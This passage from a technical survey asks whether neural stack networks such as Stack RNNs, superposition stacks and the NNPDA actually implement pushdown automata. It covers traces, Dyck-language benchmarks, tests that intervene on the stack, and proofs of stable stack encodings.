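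Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that, without extracting the automata, they can't strictly claim that their networks work for inputs of any length. They also suspect that small errors in the memory add up, because accuracy fell slightly as inputs got longer, even on some tasks they counted as solved.

### A trace of $a^nb^{2n}$

Joulin and Mikolov published a trace of a network with 20 hidden units and two stacks. They had rounded its actions and let it read only the top cell of each stack. Their table apparently prints each action next to the reading it produced. Below, each action is instead next to the symbol and reading that led to it. The string is $a^6b^{12}$, and it directly follows another string of the same kind.

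| Symbol read | Top of stack 1 | Top of stack 2 | Action on stack 1 | Action on stack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last b of the earlier string | empty | 0.53 | push 0.01 | pop |
| 1st a | 0.01 | 0.97 | push 0.18 | push 0.99 |
| 2nd a | 0.18 | 0.99 | push 0.32 | push 0.98 |
| 3rd a | 0.32 | 0.98 | push 0.40 | push 0.97 |
| 4th a | 0.40 | 0.97 | push 0.46 | push 0.97 |
| 5th a | 0.46 | 0.97 | push 0.52 | push 0.97 |
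| 6th a | 0.52 | 0.97 | push 0.57 | push 0.97 |
| 1st b | 0.57 | 0.97 | pop | push 0.56 |
| 2nd b | 0.52 | 0.56 | pop | push 0.01 |
| 3rd b | 0.46 | 0.01 | pop | push 0.00 |
| 4th to 6th b | 0.40, 0.32, 0.18 | 0.00 | pop | push 0.00 |
| 7th b | 0.01 | 0.00 | pop | pop |
| 8th to 10th b | empty | 0.00 | pop | pop |
| 11th b | empty | 0.01 | pop | pop |
| 12th b | empty | 0.56 | predicts a | predicts a |

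Stack 1 counts the a's and then counts down during the first half of the b's. Meanwhile, stack 2 counts these b's, starting with the special value 0.56. When stack 1 is down to its last value, stack 2 begins to pop. When 0.56 is on top again, the string is over, and the network predicts an a with probability 0.99.

All the a's are the same input symbol, but the value the network pushes onto stack 1 rises from 0.18 to 0.57. Each pushed value depends on the previous top, so a longer string could produce more values. Because a PDA has a finite stack alphabet, we have to decide which values count as the same stack symbol.

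For this trace it's fairly easy. On stack 1, let Z stand for 0.01 and X for everything from 0.18 to 0.57. On stack 2, let H stand for 0.97 to 0.99, M for 0.53 to 0.56, and L for 0.00 and 0.01. The trace then reduces to five rules:

| Symbol read | Top of stack 1 | Top of stack 2 | Action on stack 1 | Action on stack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Z or X | H | push X | push H |
| b | X | H | pop | push M |
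| b | X | M or L | pop | push L |
| b | Z or empty | L | pop | pop |
| b | empty | M | push Z | pop, and predict a |

These rules work for every $n \ge 2$. After $n$ a's, stack 1 contains a Z and $n$ X's. The first $n$ b's remove the X's and put one M and $n-1$ L's on stack 2. The next $n-1$ b's remove the L's, so M is on top exactly when the network reads the last b. For abb, the machine would need a rule for reading b with Z and M on top, a combination that never occurs in the trace. One could find this rule by giving the controller that input and those stack readings, because the controller has no other memory.

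The five rules fit every step of this one trace, but they lose some information. As the network reads more a's, the probability it assigns to another a falls from 0.99 to 0.90. This fall can only come from the stack values, since the input is the same each time. A machine with a single symbol X would give the same prediction at every depth from the second a onwards. One would also need to check that the values pushed for $n = 60$ still lead to the same actions.

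An ordinary PDA can recognize the language with one stack. It pushes a symbol for each a and pops one for every second b, using its state to remember whether the number of b's so far is odd or even. This machine is smaller, but the network does not implement it. With $R = 0$, the network had no state in which to store whether the number was odd or even. Stack 2 also doesn't become empty between strings, because every string leaves its H's on the stack.

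### Binary addition and the power of several stacks

Joulin and Mikolov also trained a network with 100 hidden units and ten stacks to add binary numbers. Given 101+1=, it had to write the sum, starting with the last digit. The two numbers together had fewer than 20 digits in training and up to 60 in testing. Some of the networks generalized perfectly, while others overfitted to short numbers.

They plotted the actions and top values of one successful network and worked out what each stack was for:

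| Stack | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 | records whether the network is reading the first number, reading the second or writing the sum |
| 3 | holds the first number briefly and later the second |
| 4 | records the length of the second number as a one followed by zeros |
| 5 | helps to hold the first number and later stores the carry |
| 6 | holds the first number until the addition |

When writing the sum, the network pops stacks 3, 4 and 6. The last digits of both numbers are on top, so it can add them, write one digit, update the carry on stack 5 and move on to the next pair. For 101+1, it adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds the carry to the 0 in the first number, writes 1, and writes the remaining 1 unchanged.

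This interpretation is based on a plot, and Joulin and Mikolov did not test it by changing the stacks. If stack 5 stores the carry, flipping its value partway through the sum should change the next digits as a wrong carry would. The code for the addition and counting tasks is still public in Facebook's archived *Stack RNN* repository, so one could retrain such a network and run this test.

The machine in the plot is not a PDA. With one stack, the digits of the second number would lie on top of those of the first, and a PDA could not reach both last digits at once. Delétang and colleagues gave the addition task to Stack RNNs with one stack, and the best scored 52.7 percent, where guessing gives 50. They wrote each number starting with its last digit, but the second number still came after the first. No PDA recognizes $a^nb^nc^n$ either, although the ten-stack network predicted it perfectly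 up to $n = 60$.

In principle, two stacks are enough to simulate the tape of a Turing machine. One stack holds the part of the tape to the left of the current position, and the other holds the part to the right. To move along the tape, the machine pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) therefore rates a Stack RNN with one stack as equal to a deterministic PDA and one with two stacks as equal to a Turing machine. The trained networks are less powerful than these ratings imply, because they perform only one action per stack for each symbol they read, whereas a PDA or Turing machine can take further actions without reading another symbol.

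Extracting a PDA from a network with several stacks therefore requires showing that one stack is enough. DuSell notes that several stacks of numbers with identical actions are equivalent to one stack whose cells hold vectors, so one can merge stacks that always push and pop together. If a stack only distinguishes a few situations, as stack 1 in the addition network seems to, one can move its content into the automaton's state. Neither method works for stacks 3 and 6, because they hold numbers of any length and fill up at different times.

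### Dyck languages with up to six kinds of bracket

*Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) tests similar networks on languages that can't be recognized by counting alone. The Stack-RNN has a single stack, whose only operations are push and pop, and it reads only the top cell. The Stack-LSTM uses an LSTM as its controller. The Baby-NTM has a fixed-size memory that it can also rotate, moving the last cell to the front or the first cell to the end.

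At every step, the network had to predict the set of symbols that could come next. After "([", for example, this set contains both opening brackets and the closing square bracket. A string counted as correct only if every predicted set was right. This criterion is demanding even though the test strings were all legal, because the network also had to exclude every illegal next symbol.

For Dyck-2 and Dyck-3, the networks had eight hidden units and one number per memory cell. They were trained on 5,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. On Dyck-6, no network of this size exceeded 60.38 percent, so Suzgun and colleagues used twelve hidden units, five numbers per cell and 15,000 training strings. The table shows the percentage of test strings that the networks processed correctly, averaged over ten runs.

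| Network | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-6, larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a stack | 1.39 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Joulin and Mikolov's Stack RNN | 70.00 | 66.72 | 99.70 |
| Stack-RNN | 99.99 | 80.00 | 99.85 |
| Stack-LSTM | 87.51 | 55.49 | 98.23 |
| Baby-NTM | 68.73 | 44.51 | 99.87 |

On Dyck-3, eight of the ten Stack-RNNs were perfect and the other two got nothing right, a split that the averages don't show. An extraction would therefore have to start from a particular trained network, since the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that there is a correct machine to find.

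Suzgun and colleagues also tried a softmax with an adjustable temperature, which can sharpen the action weights during training. They were surprised that it did not generally improve results on Dyck-2. Its effect on the larger languages is unclear because the published tables list identical numbers for the Stack-RNN and the Stack-LSTM with this softmax, which looks like a copying error.

The marked palindrome language was again difficult. With one number per cell, only three of 90 runs learned it. The networks did much better on a version that replaced a, b and c with x, y and z after the marker. Suzgun and colleagues think the networks had trouble with the original because both halves used the same letters. This fits the difficulty Sun and colleagues had found, because with separate letters the controller can determine when to pop from the current input alone. With five numbers per cell,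 the networks learned the original language almost perfectly.

### What the plots show

The paper describes the networks as "emulating pushdown automata" and supports this with plots of their memory. The published plots for Dyck-2 and Dyck-3 come from Baby-NTMs, although the Stack-RNN had the best average on both languages. Suzgun and colleagues report that the plots for the other networks looked similar, but that some of these networks had learned more complex representations.

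On a Dyck-2 string, the Baby-NTM mainly used one operation for each kind of opening bracket and a third for both closing brackets. For "(" it rotated the memory to the right, and for "[" it shifted the memory to the right and dropped the last cell. In both cases it then added a new value to the first cell. Both operations act as a push as long as the last cell is empty, which it always was in the tests, because the memory had 104 cells and no string had more than 100 symbols. On a string with deeper nesting, the rotation would bring old content back to the top, which a PDA's push never does.

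The plots also show a special value at the bottom of the used memory, about 0.45 in the Dyck-2 network. The network uses it to detect when no brackets are open, and then predicts only opening brackets. In the Dyck-3 network, the corresponding value was 0.22 in the first half of the string and 0.21 in the second. Treating these as one symbol is natural, but it assumes that the controller responds to both in the same way, which a plot doesn't prove.

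These plots leave out the controller's state, which matters because the stack reading lags behind. DuSell and Cotterell point out that a network that changes its stack at one step can't read the result until the next. Suppose a network has read "([" and now reads "]". It must predict that ")" may follow, but the top cell it reads still belongs to the square bracket it is about to pop.

The usual machine for Dyck-2, which stores each open bracket as one symbol, could not make this prediction with such a reading. A network can avoid this problem by keeping the innermost open bracket in its hidden state and the outer ones on the stack, like the variant of the palindrome machine whose stack is one letter shorter. It can also push values that record both a bracket and the one beneath it. These are two different automata for the same language, and the paper does not establish which one the networks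 run. Joulin and Mikolov's network can avoid the problem by reading two cells.

Suzgun and colleagues did not extract a table of moves or test the networks by changing the memory. They give good evidence that the networks agree with their target languages on strings of up to 100 symbols, and suggestive evidence about the stack actions in the plotted strings.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) later tested the Stack-LSTM and the Baby-NTM more strictly on long strings, after retraining them to predict probabilities for the next symbol. On $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$, a Stack-LSTM trained on 100 strings passed on the next 10,000, up to $a^{120}b^{120}c^{240}$, when errors were allowed on 0.5 percent of the predictable symbols. When no errors were allowed, neither network passed, even when trained on up to 1,000 strings and tested on an equal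 number.

The small allowance matters because it can cover an error on the one symbol that requires counting. On $a^{1000}b^{1000}$, a network that always predicts another b after the first is wrong only at the end of the string, so it scores 99.9 percent without counting. On Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, neither network passed even with the allowance. Lan and colleagues trained on fewer strings than Suzgun and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But Lan and colleagues conclude that the networks with memory had mostly learned approximations, so an exact automaton extracted from such a network would disagree with the network on some long strings.

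## Networks that do not use their stack as a stack

A controller with a hidden state gives the network a memory other than the stack. If the hidden state alone can reduce the training error, the stack actions can be almost arbitrary. The network may also use the stack in a way that no PDA would, for instance by storing everything in the top item. In both cases an experimenter can still round the actions and write down an automaton.

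### Vectors with strengths

Researchers have studied this problem mainly on the neural stack. Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, adapted the NNPDA's stack of lengths so that it holds vectors. At step $t$, the controller outputs a vector $v_t$, a push strength $d_t$ and a pop strength $u_t$, with both strengths between 0 and 1. The stack pops first and then pushes. The amount of $v_i$ still on the stack after step $t$ is its strength $s_t[i]$:

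$$s_t[t] = d_t, \qquad s_t[i] = \max\Big(0,\; s_{t-1}[i] - \max\big(0,\; u_t - \sum_{j=i+1}^{t-1} s_{t-1}[j]\big)\Big) \quad \text{for } i < t.$$

The inner sum is the total strength above $v_i$. A pop uses itself up on those vectors first, and only the remainder reduces $v_i$. The reading covers the top of the stack down to a total strength of 1, as in the NNPDA:

$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \min\Big(s_t[i],\; \max\big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{j=i+1}^{t} s_t[j]\big)\Big)\, v_i.$$

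Here is an example with three steps. The last column shows the discrete stack that results from rounding both strengths at 0.5.

| Step | Pop | Push | Strengths of $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Reading | Rounded stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.9\,v_1$ | $v_1$ |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6 | $0.6\,v_2 + 0.4\,v_1$ | $v_1\,v_2$ |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5, 0, 0.7 | $0.7\,v_3 + 0.3\,v_1$ | $v_1\,v_3$ |

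The first pop has no effect because the stack is empty. The third pop removes all of $v_2$ and then 0.2 of $v_1$. Because push and pop are separate, the rounded network can replace the top item in one step, which the NNPDA's single action neuron could not do. But the vectors have no labels, so an extraction must also cluster them into stack symbols.

Grefenstette and colleagues trained an LSTM with this stack to reverse strings of 8 to 64 symbols from an alphabet of 128. It then reversed every test string of 65 to 128 symbols, while the best LSTM without a stack reversed 4 percent. One would expect this of a network that pushes the whole string and then pops it.

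The same architecture also learned to copy strings in their original order. It copied 89 percent of new strings of the training lengths correctly, but none of the longer ones. No machine with a single stack can copy words of every length in order, because it could then also check whether a string consists of a word, a marker and the same word again, which no PDA can do. The network must therefore use a method that works only up to a certain length. Its stack actions would round to pushes and pops as easily as those of the network that reverses strings.

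### A stack that holds one vector

In early experiments, Grefenstette and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the controller's random initial weights. They traced this to controllers that pop more strongly than they push. Suppose $u_{t+1} \ge d_t$ at every step. Each pop then removes all of the previous vector, only the newest vector is ever on the stack, and the reading is

$$r_t = d_t\, v_t.$$

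The controller computes both factors at step $t$ and receives their product at step $t+1$. The stack acts as an extra hidden layer that carries information forward by one step and has no depth.

It is hard to train a network out of this state. Each pop already empties the stack, so making it slightly stronger or weaker changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. A push affects only the next reading, so the error does not directly reflect any benefit of keeping the vector longer. Grefenstette and colleagues solved the problem by initializing the pop bias to −1, which gives an initial pop strength of about 0.27 if the other inputs cancel out. On short copying tasks, this produced the intended behaviour from every random start they tried.

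Rounding can badly misrepresent such a network. If the network pushes with strength 0.4 and pops with strength 0.45 at every step, both strengths round to zero and the discrete stack stays empty, even though the controller reads $0.4\,v_t$ and can use it as memory. With a push of 0.8 and a pop of 0.9, the rounded machine replaces its top symbol at every step and never holds more than one, which is a fair description of the network.

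A network that never pops can end up with the same kind of memory. If every push has strength 1, the reading is just the newest vector, $r_t = v_t$. The rounded stack grows by one symbol per step, but the network never reads anything below the top. It can produce the same readings and output as the network whose stack stays at height one.

### What Hao and colleagues found inside

In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) inspected neural stacks on six small tasks. They compared an LSTM controller with a linear one, which has no hidden state and computes everything from the current input and what it last read from the stack. They trained each network on 800 examples and tested it on strings about twice as long. The table gives the median test accuracy of ten networks, in percent.

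| Task | Linear controller, stack | LSTM controller, stack | LSTM, no stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a binary string | 100.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| Predict the next closing bracket (two kinds) | 80.3 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| Evaluate Boolean formulas | 91.2 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| Choose "has" or "have" in English-like sentences | 68.8 | 88.8 | 88.2 |

The linear controller learned a recognizable stack strategy only for reversal. It pushed a copy of the input, then popped it to produce the output. In a variant where the output had to omit certain symbols, it pushed only the symbols it would need later. An automaton extracted from these networks would probably describe their runs. But training could fail even here, and the worst of the ten networks scored 49.3 percent.

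The LSTM controller pushed and popped uniformly throughout the reversal task, both when reading and when writing. Hao and colleagues conclude that it relied on its hidden state. Its stack barely improved the score on any task in the table.

This seems to contradict the perfect reversals by Grefenstette and colleagues, who also used an LSTM controller. One possible reason is that their strings contained more information. A binary string of ten symbols, the average length in Hao and colleagues' training data, contains 10 bits, and Hao and colleagues' LSTM had ten hidden units. A string of 64 symbols from Grefenstette and colleagues' alphabet of 128 contains 448 bits, which is much harder to keep in a hidden state, even one with several hundred units. Grefenstette and colleagues also had practically unlimited training data and the bias against popping, so the comparison doesn't show which difference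 was responsible.

For brackets, the linear controller never popped at all. With pushes close to 1, its reading is approximately the last vector, and the formula for the pushed vector becomes

$$v_t \approx \sigma\big(W_v\,[x_t,\, v_{t-1}] + b_v\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This is an ordinary recurrent network without a stack. Its hidden state has two numbers, because the vectors had two components.

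Such a network can still score well because the task is easier than it looks. In the training data, 43.8 percent of opening brackets were followed immediately by their partners. A network that always closes the bracket it has just read, and otherwise guesses one fixed kind, is right on those cases and on about half of the rest:

$$0.438 + 0.562 \times 0.5 \approx 0.719.$$

Hao and colleagues suggest that training often fails to find the stack strategy because few examples require the full stack, and small changes to an unstructured memory steadily improve performance. A working stack strategy needs the right pushes and pops together, so gradient descent has to find it partly by luck.

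The results were better in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, where Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a network with an LSTM controller to reverse sequences. It used a superposition stack whose action weights depended only on the input and the stack's contents, not on the hidden state. From plots of the actions, they guessed that the network pushed the input and later popped it. They then took the same memory cell from 500 runs, labeled each copy with the item that this strategy would have stored there, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The labels formed clear clusters for the right guess but were mixed together for deliberately wrong ones. The clusters are good evidence of what the cells contain, but they can't show that the output depends on those contents.

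### Parity, English text and random actions

The choice of controller determines where a network stores parity, which is whether a symbol has occurred an odd or even number of times. The NNPDA that Das and colleagues trained on parity used only its states, although it could have pushed on every odd occurrence and popped on every even one. Hao and colleagues' linear controller had no state, so on a delayed version of the problem it stored the parity in the vectors it pushed. After reading a 1, it pushed one of two vectors, depending on the parity so far. It reached 100 percent accuracy, also without alternating pushes and pops.

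On English text, the Stack RNN's memory was even less like a PDA's. Joulin and Mikolov trained it to predict the next word in newspaper text and observed that it stored an "exponentially decaying bag of words", a fading record of which words had occurred. A superposition stack can do this by pushing with a constant weight $p$ and putting the remaining $1-p$ on no-operation. The top cell then contains

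$$p\,v_t + p(1-p)\,v_{t-1} + p(1-p)^2\,v_{t-2} + \dots$$

With $p = 0.2$, the current word has weight 0.2 and the word ten places back has weight about 0.02. Rounding this network's actions would destroy its memory, because no-operation has the larger weight at every step, so nothing would be pushed onto the stack. With $p = 0.6$, every action would round to a push, and only the latest word would be on top of the stack.

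The bag of words was useful all the same. The Stack RNN reached a perplexity of 118, compared with 129 for a simple recurrent network and 115 for an LSTM. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.)

The actions of neural stacks trained on English can also look grammatical. In *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019) fixed the pop strength at 1 and let the push strength vary from 0 to 4. They built a tree for each sentence by repeatedly splitting it at the word with the strongest push. These trees scored 31.2 out of 100 against expert trees, while trees that always branch to the right scored 13.1. However, the stack did not improve the network's predictions. The network's perplexity was 92.8 with the stack, compared with 91.7 for a plain LSTM.

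The trees are weaker evidence of a pushdown strategy than they seem. Push strengths clustered around 0.5 for nouns and were usually above 2.5 for verbs. Transitive verbs received higher strengths than intransitive ones. Merrill and colleagues suspect that fixed strengths for prepositions explain some of the errors in the trees. If the current word largely determines the push strength, a list of words with their typical strengths might produce similar trees without any stack.

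*Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (Kato, Ueda and Miyao, 2025) compares learned stack actions with random ones to find out whether the learned actions matter. It uses a game in which a sender encodes a meaning as a string of symbols and a receiver has to recover it. The receiver was a Stack LSTM, a neural stack with an LSTM controller. In one condition it learned its push, pop and read strengths, and in another it drew them at random for every message. In a third, all strengths were fixed at 1, so each vector replaced the one before and the stack was only an extra hidden layer.

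When the meanings were strings of nested brackets, random strengths tended to do worse as the number of bracket types rose from one to four and then nine. With one type, the receiver only has to keep track of depth. For meanings without nesting, such as four attributes with eight possible values each, random strengths tended to give higher accuracy than the alternatives. In these cases, however, random strengths also made the receiver worse at predicting the symbols of messages about unseen meanings as it improved on the training messages.

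Learned actions therefore seem to matter when the task requires remembering an order. But Kato and colleagues contrast random strengths with both learned and fixed ones, and don't claim that learned strengths work better than fixed ones. A network may not need a working stack even to achieve their bracket results.

### Rounding always gives some machine

Thresholds turn any push and pop strengths into one of four discrete actions, and clustering assigns every hidden vector to a state. These steps produce a table of moves from any network, even an untrained one, although some entries may conflict. Extracting an automaton is therefore not evidence that the network computes with one.

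Even step agreement doesn't show that a network relies on its stack, because the stack may have no influence on whether the network accepts a string. A network could track the parity of the a's in its hidden state while also pushing on every a and popping on every b. The extracted PDA would describe its run correctly, but deleting the stack would leave a two-state finite automaton that accepts the same strings.

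If the hidden state stores whole words, each word needs its own cluster, and so its own state in the extracted automaton. If the extraction requires more and more states as the strings get longer, the network is probably storing the strings in its controller.

### Simple checks

The easiest check is to train the same network without its stack. The performance of Hao and colleagues' LSTMs hardly changed when they did this, so any automaton built from those networks' stack actions is suspect. Removing the stack also removes weights, so the comparison needs networks of similar size. DuSell and Cotterell, for example, adjusted the width of all their models so that each had about 200,000 parameters. This check shows whether a task requires a stack, but not what a particular trained network does, because one network may use its stack for work that another does in its hidden state.

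High accuracy is poor evidence that a network uses its stack as a stack. In *Exploring Learnability in Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, Das and Mali (2024) left parts of some networks random and tested them on $a^nb^nc^n$ strings of 200 to 400 symbols. A fully trained Stack RNN scored 81 percent, a partly random one scored 97 percent, and an LSTM in which apparently only the output layer was trainable scored 99 percent. Presumably the partly random networks could score this high because most symbols in these strings just repeat the one before. The paper is inconsistent about which part of the Stack RNN was trained. Das and Mali write in the abstract that they froze the memory, but in the tables they describe it as the only part they trained. In either case, a high score on this test doesn't require a learned stack algorithm.

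Limiting the controller makes it harder for the network to solve a task without using the stack. The controller can be made linear, or its recurrent weights can be set to zero, as Joulin and Mikolov did for their counting tasks. Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, propose a milder restriction for networks with other kinds of external memory. They had seen a network produce partly correct copies without reading from the places where it had written. In their design, the hidden state still controls reading and writing, but the output depends only on the current input and what the network reads from memory.

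A smaller controller doesn't guarantee a stack strategy, as the linear controller for brackets shows. With Taguchi and Tsuruoka's design, a stack network could still push its hidden state at every step and immediately read it back. These changes also require training a new network, which is easier to interpret but doesn't explain the original one.

Interfering with a trained network tests that network directly. The simplest version is to replace the stack reading with zeros throughout. If the output stays the same, the network does not need its stack. If the output changes, the stack could still be just a hidden layer. Two more specific interventions can separate these cases. One gives the controller a false reading for a single step and leaves the stack itself alone. The other deletes everything on the stack that lies below the current reading. For a network that has read a string and is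 about to write it in reverse, one would expect:

| Where the network keeps the string | One false reading | Deleting what lies below the reading |
|---|---|---|
| on the stack, one symbol per item | one wrong symbol, then correct output | the first symbol is right, the later ones are wrong |
| in the newest vector | errors from that step onwards | little or no effect |
| in the hidden state | little or no effect | little or no effect |

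In the first case, the next pop uncovers the correct item, so the network recovers. In the second, each new vector depends on the previous reading, so the network passes on the false information.

The false stack reading should be one that the network produces in other runs, because a vector the controller has never received could disrupt it even if it normally ignores the stack. Swapping whole stacks between runs also meets this condition.

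## Proofs that a soft stack keeps tracking a discrete one

Testing a network on strings, or swapping values inside it, covers only finitely many cases. Small errors may still build up on longer strings, as they did on ababcbaba. A proof could cover strings of every length, but it requires a stack that removes its own errors.

Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) designed such a stack in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*. They later added a result on Turing machines and retitled the paper *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*. It appeared in *Information Sciences* in 2024 as *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine with finite precision and time*.

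Their example of the problem is the NNPDA, whose stack stores each symbol with a length, so leftover lengths add up. If the controller repeatedly pushes *a* with length 0.98 and then pops a length of 0.97, a whole *a* of length 1 is left on the stack after 100 push-pop pairs.

### A sigmoid on every cell

The new stack is a list of cells $K_0, K_1, \dots$ with $K_0$ on top. Each cell holds one number between 0 and 1 for every stack symbol. On the corresponding discrete stack $\bar K$, a full cell has a single 1 and an empty cell has only zeros. The controller supplies a push value $p_+$, a pop value $p_-$ and a vector $C$ to push. The new content of cell $i$ is

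$$K_i' = h_H\Big(p_+ K_{i-1} + p_- K_{i+1} + (1-p_+-p_-)\,K_i - \tfrac12\Big), \qquad h_H(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Hx}}.$$

For the top cell, $C$ takes the place of $K_{i-1}$. The expression in brackets, apart from the $-\frac12$, is Joulin and Mikolov's superposition stack. The sigmoid $h_H$ then moves every number above 1/2 towards 1 and every number below 1/2 towards 0. The constant $H$ sets the sigmoid's steepness.

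This only works if $H$ is large enough. When the controller leaves the stack alone, each number changes from $x$ to $h_H(x-\frac12)$. This map fixes 1/2, where its slope is $H/4$. If $H$ is 4 or less, every number drifts to 1/2 and the stack loses its content. With $H = 1$, for instance, a 1 becomes 0.62, then 0.53, then 0.51. If $H$ is above 4, numbers move away from 1/2 and settle near 0 or 1.

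The table continues the example of pushing with 0.98 and popping with 0.97, starting from an empty stack. For the two stacks made of cells, the remaining weight goes to no-operation.

| Push-pop pairs | Stack of lengths: amount of a left | Superposition stack: a in the top cell | With the sigmoid, $H = 12$: a in the top cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
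| 100 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

The sigmoid cannot make a cell exactly empty, so 0.004 of a remains, but this amount doesn't grow.

The controller is a third-order network like the NNPDA's. With $Q$ for the state neurons, $I$ for the one-hot input and $R$ for the stack reading, the next state is

$$Q_i' = h_H\Big(\sum_{j,k,l} W_{ijkl}\, Q_j I_k R_l - \tfrac12\Big).$$

The reading consists of the top cell and one extra number, which is near 1 when that cell is nearly empty. Similar sums, with their own weights and no sigmoid, give $p_+$, $p_-$ and $C$.

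### Why the error stays small

The theorem compares this network with a PDA whose rules someone has written into the weights. It makes four assumptions:

- The PDA is deterministic and makes exactly one move per input symbol, which pushes one symbol, pops one symbol or leaves the stack unchanged.
- Each weight is 1 if it belongs to one of the PDA's rules and 0 otherwise.
- The network starts in exactly the PDA's start state, with the same stack.
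- The allowed error $\epsilon$ is sufficiently small, and $H$ is sufficiently large for that $\epsilon$.

Then, on every input string and at every step $t$,

$$\max_i |Q_i^t - \bar Q_i^t| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{i,j} |K_{ij}^t - \bar K_{ij}^t| \le \epsilon,$$

where the bars mark the PDA's values and $K_{ij}$ is the number for symbol $j$ in cell $i$. The bound does not depend on the length of the string.

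The proof follows the error through one step. Suppose that the push value, the pop value, the pushed vector and every cell are off by at most $\epsilon$. The push term in the formula is then off by at most $2\epsilon$, because both the push value and the cell it multiplies may be wrong. The same holds for the pop term. The no-operation term is off by at most $3\epsilon$, since it depends on both action values and a cell. The total is at most $7\epsilon$. If $\epsilon < 1/14$, this is less than 1/2, so every number is still on the correct side of 1/2. The sigmoid brings it back to within $\epsilon$ of its ideal value if

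$$H \ge \frac{\ln\big((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\big)}{\frac12 - 7\epsilon}.$$

The largest error in the table's action values is $\epsilon = 0.03$, and $H = 12$ is just enough for this error. The next step again starts with an error of at most $\epsilon$, so the same argument applies to every step, however long the string is.

The published proof has a small gap. Stogin and colleagues say that the push and pop values are also within $\epsilon$ of their ideal values, but these don't pass through a sigmoid. In a PDA with three states that pushes in all of them, the push value is the sum of the three state neurons multiplied by the sum of the reading. If the active neuron is at 1, the other two are at 0.01 and the reading is exact, the push value is 1.02, so its error is twice the largest error in any neuron.

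This is easy to repair. With $n$ states and $m$ stack symbols, the error in the action values is at most about $(n+m+1)\epsilon$. A smaller $\epsilon$ keeps the total error below 1/2, and a larger $H$ then brings it back to $\epsilon$. The two-state palindrome machine with its trap state has $n = 3$ and $m = 2$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the mixed cells are off by at most about 0.33 before the sigmoid, and $H = 30$ is enough. So a network with those weights would follow the palindrome machine on strings of any length if its stack had room for them.

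### From a known automaton to a network

The theorem constructs a network from a PDA, which is the reverse of extraction. Stogin and colleagues work through the weights for balanced parentheses. Their PDA has two states, "acceptable" and "rejected", and one stack symbol.

| Input | Stack | Next state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | any | unchanged | push |
| ) | not empty | unchanged | pop |
| ) | empty | rejected | pop, without effect |
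| end of string | not empty | rejected | none |
| end of string | empty | unchanged | none |

For example, when the input is a closing bracket and the stack is empty, the third row sets the weights from either state to "rejected" to 1. The corresponding weights to "acceptable" are 0.

Stogin and colleagues state their result for "any" PDA, but their definition of a PDA includes only deterministic real-time machines. The result therefore doesn't cover palindromes without a marker, or languages that a deterministic PDA can recognize only with $\varepsilon$-moves.

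The revision joins two of these stacks into a tape and proves the same kind of bound for Turing machines. Using a small universal Turing machine from earlier work, it concludes that a network with six states and four tape symbols can simulate any Turing machine.

One can also read the rules back from the weights, as in an NNPDA with one-hot states. In the 2020 text, Stogin and colleagues write that when the grammar is unknown, the model "can be interpreted to extract the corresponding state machine". But neither the 2020 text nor the revision reports any experiments, so neither shows a machine extracted from a trained network. The only worked example is the parenthesis weights, which the authors chose by hand.

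### Certifying a trained network

The theorem could still certify an extracted machine. Stogin and colleagues note that the weights only need to be close to the ideal ones, though they don't say how close. That suggests the following procedure for a trained network of this form:

1. Round every weight to 0 or 1.
2. Check that the result is a deterministic PDA. Each combination of state, input and reading must lead to exactly one next state and at most one stack action, and each push must store exactly one symbol.
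3. Measure the largest difference between a trained weight and its rounded value.
4. Include this difference in the error bound, and check that some $\epsilon$ satisfies the bound for the network's $H$.

If the last check succeeds, rounding the network's state and stack at 0.5 gives the PDA's state and stack after every step. This establishes step agreement on strings of every length without using test strings. In the palindrome example, with $H = 30$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, weights within 0.001 of 0 or 1 would pass.

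The proof also establishes causal agreement for changes that a PDA could represent, because the proof of a single step doesn't depend on how the network reached its current state. If an experimenter replaces the stack with another stack of whole symbols, or switches the network to another one-hot state, the network and the PDA both start from the new configuration, and the same bound applies from there. A controller that also kept a copy of the word would fail the check, because its weights would not match the table.

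A trained network may well fail the check even if it works perfectly, because its states may not be one-hot, as in the NNPDA for parentheses. Such a network might be just as stable, but this theorem wouldn't prove it. That would require a similar bound for the codes the network learned.

The sigmoid also makes training harder. Each step multiplies small changes to a full cell, and the gradient through it, by the slope of the sigmoid, which is about 0.03 for $H = 12$ and 0.00001 for $H = 30$. With $H = 12$, the training signal for a symbol pushed ten steps earlier is smaller by a factor of about $10^{15}$, so gradient descent can hardly learn from it. One could start with a smaller $H$ and raise it during training, as Joulin and Mikolov did with their controller's weights. However, the stack doesn't keep its content at all when $H$ is below 4, so the range of $H$ that allows both training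 and storage may be narrow.

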